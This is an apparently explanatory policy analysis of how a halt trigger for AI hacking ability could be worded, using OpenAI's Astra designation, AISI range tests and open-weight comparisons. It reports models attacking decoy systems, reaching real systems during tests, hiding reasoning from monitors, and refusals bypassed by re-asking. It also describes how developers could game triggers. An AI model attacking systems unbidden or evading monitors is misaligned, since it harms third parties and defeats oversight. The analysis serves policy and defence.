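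The threshold did have an effect from 7 August. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical after tests over the previous few days, and that it had paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. With no human baseline to compare Astra with, OpenAI's decision to act without proof may have mattered more than the exact wording of the threshold.

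OpenAI never fully applied the instruction to halt further development, since Astra work that met the stricter rules continued. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it had already restarted the large run, and it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, so there was nothing left to halt. Under that interpretation, a company that prepares its safeguards while a designation is pending may never have to stop.

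OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision, and it judged Astra by the 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would not depend on a capability threshold, so it would not need a baseline for hacking tools.

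### What OpenAI compared Astra with

OpenAI based the designation on the absolute wording of the threshold and on Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, shown mainly by the exploits described earlier. It did not specify which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. Its summary, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", resembles the first condition but is looser. The summary leaves out "all severity levels" and rules out only a person guiding each step, while the condition rules out any human intervention.

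"Many" is the hardest part to establish. OpenAI's expert-led tests used one browser and one operating system, and Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network better supports the second condition, although that network had no human defenders. The designation was reasonable as a precaution, but a strict reader of OpenAI's published evidence could have concluded that Astra fell short.

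OpenAI handled biology differently in the same model's system card. On a virology test, it set the warning level at 31%, the score of roughly the top fifth of 36 experts, and Astra scored 56%. On a DNA design task, it had previously required a model to beat a free program called Ledidi 90% of the time, and Astra did so 11% of the time. OpenAI set the bar this high because Ledidi is simple and widely available, so a model would have to beat it almost always to show a real change in ability. The same reasoning applies to fuzzers and Metasploit, but the card has no equivalent test for hacking.

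Existing tools matter less for the other danger OpenAI was guarding against, that Astra would attack systems without permission. A criminal without Astra can use Metasploit, but a fuzzer would not break out of a laboratory and attack another company on its own, so almost all of this risk comes from the model.

OpenAI tested whether models would attack decoys by giving them very hard hacking tasks and leaving nearby security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the system card reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from monitors when told to.

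### Government tests

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House has finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before their release. President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June. OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration when it decided to delay Astra.

The framework's baseline is unclear. Axios reported in early August that the government had briefed selected companies but left many of their questions open, including who would review the models and how long a review would take. The framework relied on the concepts of sufficient national risk and state-of-the-art models without defining them. If "state of the art" refers to other AI models, the tests will show which model hacks best, but not how much it adds to the tools attackers already have.

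In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company does so and also serves as the safety framework that a California law requires. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. It describes the danger from hacking in relative terms, such as significantly lowering the barriers for attackers, but gives no date or set of tools to compare against.

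The document sorts hacking ability into three tiers. The lowest includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources". The middle tier repeats the High wording and specifies the attacker, requiring that the model give substantial uplift to small organisations. The top tier repeats the Critical wording. The biology baseline is again more precise, because its middle tier keeps the comparison with 2021 tools.

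"Publicly available resources" is a rolling baseline because it includes open-weight models, which trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on AISI's hacking tests. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Astra by spring 2027. Astra would then fit the lowest tier, because its help would be equivalent to publicly available resources, but its abilities would still fit the highest tier.

OpenAI makes less allowance for rivals in this document than in its own policy. When it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards. The passage doesn't mention what other companies' models can do.

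## How should a halt trigger be worded against the baseline?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set their thresholds in different ways, and a government that wanted one halt trigger for the whole industry would have to choose a wording. The table lists seven options, with hypothetical numbers.

| Option | Halt training if … |
|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | a novice with the model breaks into a target at least 30 points more often than a novice with 2021 tools |
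| Rolling baseline | a novice with the model breaks in at least 30 points more often than a novice with the best tools and models available on the day of the test |
| Absolute capability | the model takes over a hardened network by itself in at least half of its attempts |
| Cost ratio | the model makes an expensive stage of an attack at least ten times cheaper |
| Net measure | attackers gain more from the model than defenders do |
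| Observed harm | serious intrusions that involve AI double within a year |
| No cyber trigger | never because of hacking; companies and governments rely on safeguards, patching and the police |

A trigger can stop training over a model that adds little danger, or miss a model that adds a lot. Even an accurate trigger is of limited use if outsiders can't check whether a model has met it, or if a developer who wants to keep training can manipulate the test.

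### A baseline fixed at a date

A frozen baseline counts all the small gains that testers can miss if they compare each model only with its predecessor. Outsiders can also check it fairly easily, since the tools of 2021 don't change and testers need to measure them against a given target only once.

But the false alarms get worse every year. Suppose a start-up trains a model exactly as good as GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since mid-2026. The new model would far outdo 2021 tools and trip the trigger, but stopping the start-up would protect nobody, because attackers could use GLM-5.2 instead.

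Old tools also lose value for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2021 edition of Metasploit has no modules for flaws that researchers published later. A control group using it against a network with unpatched flaws from 2025 would probably fail, while a real criminal with today's free edition might get in. The AI model would then get credit for work that ordinary programmers did. Google avoids this problem by excluding generative AI, whatever the year of the tool.

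A developer can manipulate the result by choosing a strong control group. Professionals with 2021 tools succeed much more often than novices, which leaves the model less to add.

### A baseline that moves with the tools

A halt can't take away the tools that attackers already have. A rolling baseline counts only what a new model adds to them, so it raises few false alarms. The most important of these tools are open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how closely two of them follow the best closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range.

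| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the results from the range as weaker evidence, and it may slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But all the closed models in the table came out before the large jump made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI does not predict that open-weight developers will match that jump as quickly.

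Open models also cost less to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to prevent this use. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

If the gap between open-weight models and the leading models stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. A model equal to Astra would trip a trigger based on open-weight models only until that happens.

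It is harder to decide whether closed models belong in a rolling baseline, because an attacker has to get around their safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. But a whole intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI also watches accounts for misuse, so Astra is only partly available to criminals.

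Developers could easily get around a rolling baseline. Suppose the trigger is a gain of 30 points and a company is about to release a model that adds 40. If it first releases an intermediate version that adds 20, the final version adds only 20 more, and neither release trips the trigger. Checking against a rolling baseline is also harder than against a frozen one, because testers have to measure the comparison group again whenever a better tool appears.

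### An absolute bar

An absolute bar needs no comparison group, because testers only have to give the model a network and see whether it takes control. Twelve attempts by a model would cost about $2,000 at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Twelve week-long attempts by a professional tester would cost about $29,000 in wages.

Someone has to choose the threshold, though, and tests go out of date quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were learning to hack faster than people could build tests for them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which its successor solved every time.

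An absolute bar stops tracking progress once models always clear it. This matters less for a halt trigger, which has to work only once, but the bar gives no early warning if models go from never clearing it to always clearing it in one generation. It also misses a model that can't finish an attack alone but makes thousands of people better at attacking, and it raises a false alarm if ordinary attackers could already clear it just as cheaply without the model.

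A developer can manipulate the result by testing the model badly, such as by using a weak scaffold, limiting its budget or leaving its safeguards on. On the live university network, the choice of scaffold more than doubled GPT-5's score.

Companies could apply an absolute limit earlier, while a model is still in training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and its loss measures how inaccurate its predictions are. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

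In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response. He supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He aims to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, rather than to limit hacking.

A loss limit needs no baseline of hacking tools, but it would be a poor trigger for halting over hacking ability. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a sharp fall could still prompt testers to prepare harder cyber ranges.

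Pachocki's proposal also includes a way to end the halt, which a hacking trigger needs too. Once a model clears a frozen or absolute bar, every stronger model will as well, so the rule has to state what developers must achieve before they can resume training.

### The cost of each stage

A success rate can miss much of what attackers gain. With the model's help, the hypothetical expert in the first section broke into more than twice as many companies, although each attempt was hardly more likely to succeed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts this kind of change, in which AI will probably not alter what attackers aim to do but will make them faster and more efficient. A cost ratio measures that gain in efficiency directly.

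*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out a method for doing this. The idea comes from inflation statistics, which track the price of a typical basket of goods.

1. Choose a basket of typical attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
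2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost human attackers the most. The costs include time, labour, specialist knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many targets.
3. Test the model on those stages and compare its time, success rate and need for expertise with a baseline, such as people working alone or tools without AI.
4. Combine the savings into one "cost differential score", giving more weight to attacks that are more common or more serious.

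Finding the bottlenecks matters because making a short stage much faster saves little time overall. Suppose a zero-day intrusion takes a skilled team 500 hours, and two models each make one stage 20 times faster.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with model A | Hours with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Finding and exploiting a new flaw | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Moving through the network | 60 | 60 | 60 |
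| Stealing the data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 481 | 120 |

Model A cuts the cost of the whole attack by 4% and model B by 76%. A trigger that trips when any stage becomes ten times cheaper would trip for both, so model A would cause a false alarm.

The method helps defenders decide where to spend their money, as Rodriguez and colleagues intended. It is less suited to deciding when to halt training, because the score depends on the weight given to each type of attack. If zero-day attacks make up 5% of the basket and model B helps with nothing else, its average saving is 3.8%. If the weights reflect damage and zero-day attacks count for half, the saving is 38%. A developer who sets the weights can therefore decide whether the trigger trips. Much of the data behind the basket came from Google's threat researchers, so outsiders would struggle to rebuild it.

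A ratio also can't measure the danger of novices doing what they previously couldn't do at all, because someone who could not write a zero-day exploit at any price has no baseline cost to compare.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 challenges. It solved 12 at least once but none of the 12 hard ones, and 16% of its 1,270 attempts succeeded. They concluded that it could not carry out whole attacks or help much with severe ones. Their headline results are success rates, and converting those into savings would require knowing what it costs humans to solve the same challenges.

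### Gains to attackers minus gains to defenders

The four options so far cover only what attackers gain, but defenders use the same models. A halt could do harm if AI helps defenders more than attackers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that software companies are now fixing flaws at record speed, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month.

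In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the other team's machine and one to patch its own.

| Result, out of 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent broke in | 28.3% |
| The defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
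| It fixed a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| It fixed a flaw, the service stayed available and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers by the loosest standard, but there was no significant difference by the two stricter ones. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of an even balance, because a trial with 46 teams can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 20 to 30 points. The defending agents also started with full control of their own machines, while the attacking agents had only an address. Every team had AI, so the trial can't show whether AI shifted the balance, which a net measure needs to show.

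A net measure would be very hard for outsiders to check because it depends on how quickly defenders adopt AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Alexander Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

Suppose attackers succeed against 20% of organisations. AI then cuts their success rate to 10% against organisations that use it for defence and raises it to 40% against those that don't. The overall rate would rise to 25% if half of all organisations used AI for defence, but fall to 16% if four fifths did. If the halt trigger depended on the overall rate, a developer could avoid a halt by predicting rapid adoption. Even if the prediction came true, the overall rate would hide the increased risk to hospitals and small firms that adopted late.

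### Waiting for harm

An observed-harm trigger responds to real attacks, so it doesn't depend on how closely a practice network resembles a company's network. Its main weakness is delay. In Britain in September 2026, for example, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches, and in early November they still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the start of that rise and the announcement. If an open-weight model had caused the rise, nobody could have recalled the model.

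The NCSC's findings also show how an observed-harm trigger could raise a false alarm. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster and cheaper, mainly because hackers combined freely available attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of these criminals would presumably have attacked anyway, so a count of AI-assisted attacks could double because criminals had changed their tools, with little change in total harm.

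Developers would struggle to fake national statistics, but they hold many of the records that link an attack to their model, and victims often don't disclose attacks.

Observed harm works better as a halt trigger when the model itself does the damage. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. No criminal was directing them, so nobody had to estimate what a criminal could have done without AI. OpenAI's two-week pause followed an incident of this kind.

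### Having no cyber trigger

AI is arguably one more tool that serves both attackers and defenders, like the fuzzers and exploitation frameworks that nobody halted. The wave of break-ins predicted after SATAN's release in 1995 never came. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that several security specialists think established controls can manage most of the risk.

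Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, points out that companies can monitor their agents, restrict what they may do and detect unusual behaviour. This makes AI slower and less capable, but he considers that a familiar trade-off in security. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers.

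Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the agents would break in, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police.

Ciaran Martin and Tait make good arguments against halting AI because of catastrophic predictions, but their arguments are weaker against a trigger that depends on measured results. Martin objects to one forecast. Tait's point is about models that escape, but a criminal only has to pay for access to a model, and a long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs little more than a dollar.

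The argument that organisations should rely on established controls is harder to answer. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC wrote that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but it still recommended better defence. The best reply is that many organisations have not applied the controls, and Zero Energy was breached despite having many of them. A halt would give defenders time to catch up, but it would help only if they used that time.

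Having no trigger avoids false alarms and leaves nothing to check or manipulate, but it gives no protection against a danger that only a halt could prevent. That drawback is small if defences improve within months. It could be large if hospitals and water companies take years to improve theirs, in which case a trigger with a high bar looks like a reasonable precaution.

### Zero Energy against different baselines

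AISI's results on Zero Energy show how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a trigger trips when a model with its safeguards off raises a novice's chance of taking control of the research network by at least 50 percentage points.

AISI's blog post and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) report runs by three AI models but none by people or with conventional tools alone, so they lack a figure that a frozen baseline needs. EconoTimes calls GPT-5.6 Sol the control model, but Sol's failure shows only what an earlier AI model could not do.

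Both Astra models would probably trip the trigger against 2021 tools anyway. A novice with a scanner and Metasploit depends on published flaws the victim hasn't patched, and Zero Energy's patches were only a few months old. RAND's volunteers almost never finished the harder of its simulated attacks.

AISI could confirm this with a small experiment. If ten attempts without AI all failed, the true success rate without AI would be below 26%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes imply a rate of at least 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven imply at least 76%. The gain would therefore be at least 52 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 for GPT-6 Astra.

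| Baseline | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with 2021 tools | Probably trips | Probably trips |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's comparison | Almost certainly trips | Almost certainly trips |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Trips | Trips |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Does not trip |

GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the much easier Last Ones, so it would very probably fail on Zero Energy.

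If the baseline includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra does not measurably raise the chance of success, because both models succeeded in every completed run. But GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 76%, so the test could have missed an improvement of up to 24 percentage points on this network. The newer model might add more on a harder network.

A median run with the newer model also takes well under half the time and money. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for five median runs instead of two. This saving would trip a trigger that required the cost of an attack to halve, but not one that required a tenfold drop.

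The choice of attacker could reverse the result for 2021 tools. If professional red teams succeeded in 60% of attempts with those tools, no model could raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

### What a halt would prevent

Comparing a model with 2021 tools shows how dangerous it is, but comparing it with the tools attackers have now comes closer to showing what a halt would prevent, because models that have already been released stay in use.

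Suppose attackers break into a certain kind of company 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% of the time with the best open-weight model, and 60% of the time with a new closed model. The new model raises their success rate by 55 points over 2021 tools and by 35 points over what they can use today. If its developer halts before releasing it and secures the weights, the success rate stays at 25% for now. If the model is already available and its safeguards are weak, the rate stays at 60%, and a halt prevents only what the next model would have added.

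A rolling baseline uses the latest model's gain to estimate the next one's, which can't be measured yet. The estimate can be too high or too low. GPT-6.2 Astra showed no measurable gain on Zero Energy, but that is weak evidence of what its successor will do on a better-defended network.

The gap between closed and open-weight models also limits what a partial halt could achieve. If only the companies with closed models stopped, and open-weight developers kept their pace, criminals would have models as strong as today's best, without safeguards, within about 4 to 7 months, and might later have stronger ones. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers have anything equivalent. A halt covering only closed models would use up that time. Open-weight developers might slow down if they depend on ideas from the closed companies, but we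 can't tell from AISI's data whether they would.

Comparing models with tools that don't use generative AI is better for deciding whether models have become dangerous enough to stop. Comparing them with open-weight models helps to decide which developers a halt must cover and how much time it would gain.

### What a usable trigger has to specify

The following is one possible specification.

| Item | Example |
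|---|---|
| Attacker | Two people without hacking experience, using the model with its safeguards off |
| Target class | Five hardened corporate networks, each with a security team on duty |
| Budget | $1,000 of computing and one week per network |
| Comparison group | Similar people with the same time and money and current tools, but no generative AI |
| Size of gain | 50 percentage points |
| Confidence | Developers halt unless the tests rule out a gain of that size with 95% confidence |
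| Who tests | A public institute that the developer can't turn away |

Testing with safeguards off suits a decision about training, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards. A decision about release needs a test with safeguards on, because the public would use that version.

Whether a halt trigger trips can depend entirely on the class of targets tested. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and stayed at zero on the hardest. A trigger set at a 20-point gain would trip on the easy and hard challenges but not on the medium or hardest ones. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so difficulty labels don't reliably show what a model can do.

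A test with a tight budget can miss a capability. With $100 per run, fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished. Before the test, developers should also set the size of gain that would trigger a halt, because otherwise they could choose a number just above the result.

The level of confidence a trigger requires adds more to the testing burden than any other part of its wording. If a trigger requires proof of danger, testers need many networks. If a model broke into all five, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it can break into at least 55% of networks of that kind. To prove a 50-point gain, the model would have to break into eleven networks while the comparison group failed on all of them. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so several more models would probably be released before testers had that proof.

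The example reverses the burden of proof, so the trigger trips unless the tests rule out a 50-point gain. If the model fails on all five networks, the share it could break into is below 45%, with the same confidence, which rules out that gain. This works only with five or more networks. It also produces more false alarms, because a single success out of five would be compatible with a true share as high as 66%, so one success could trip the trigger. OpenAI used a similar standard in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

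The tester needs a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply, so under a voluntary arrangement the developer could refuse the test. The tester also has to keep the networks secret, or developers could train on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would help outsiders check how well a developer had tested its model, but Anthropic would still decide whether to let them in. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models, but a trigger tied to that range today would bind only OpenAI.
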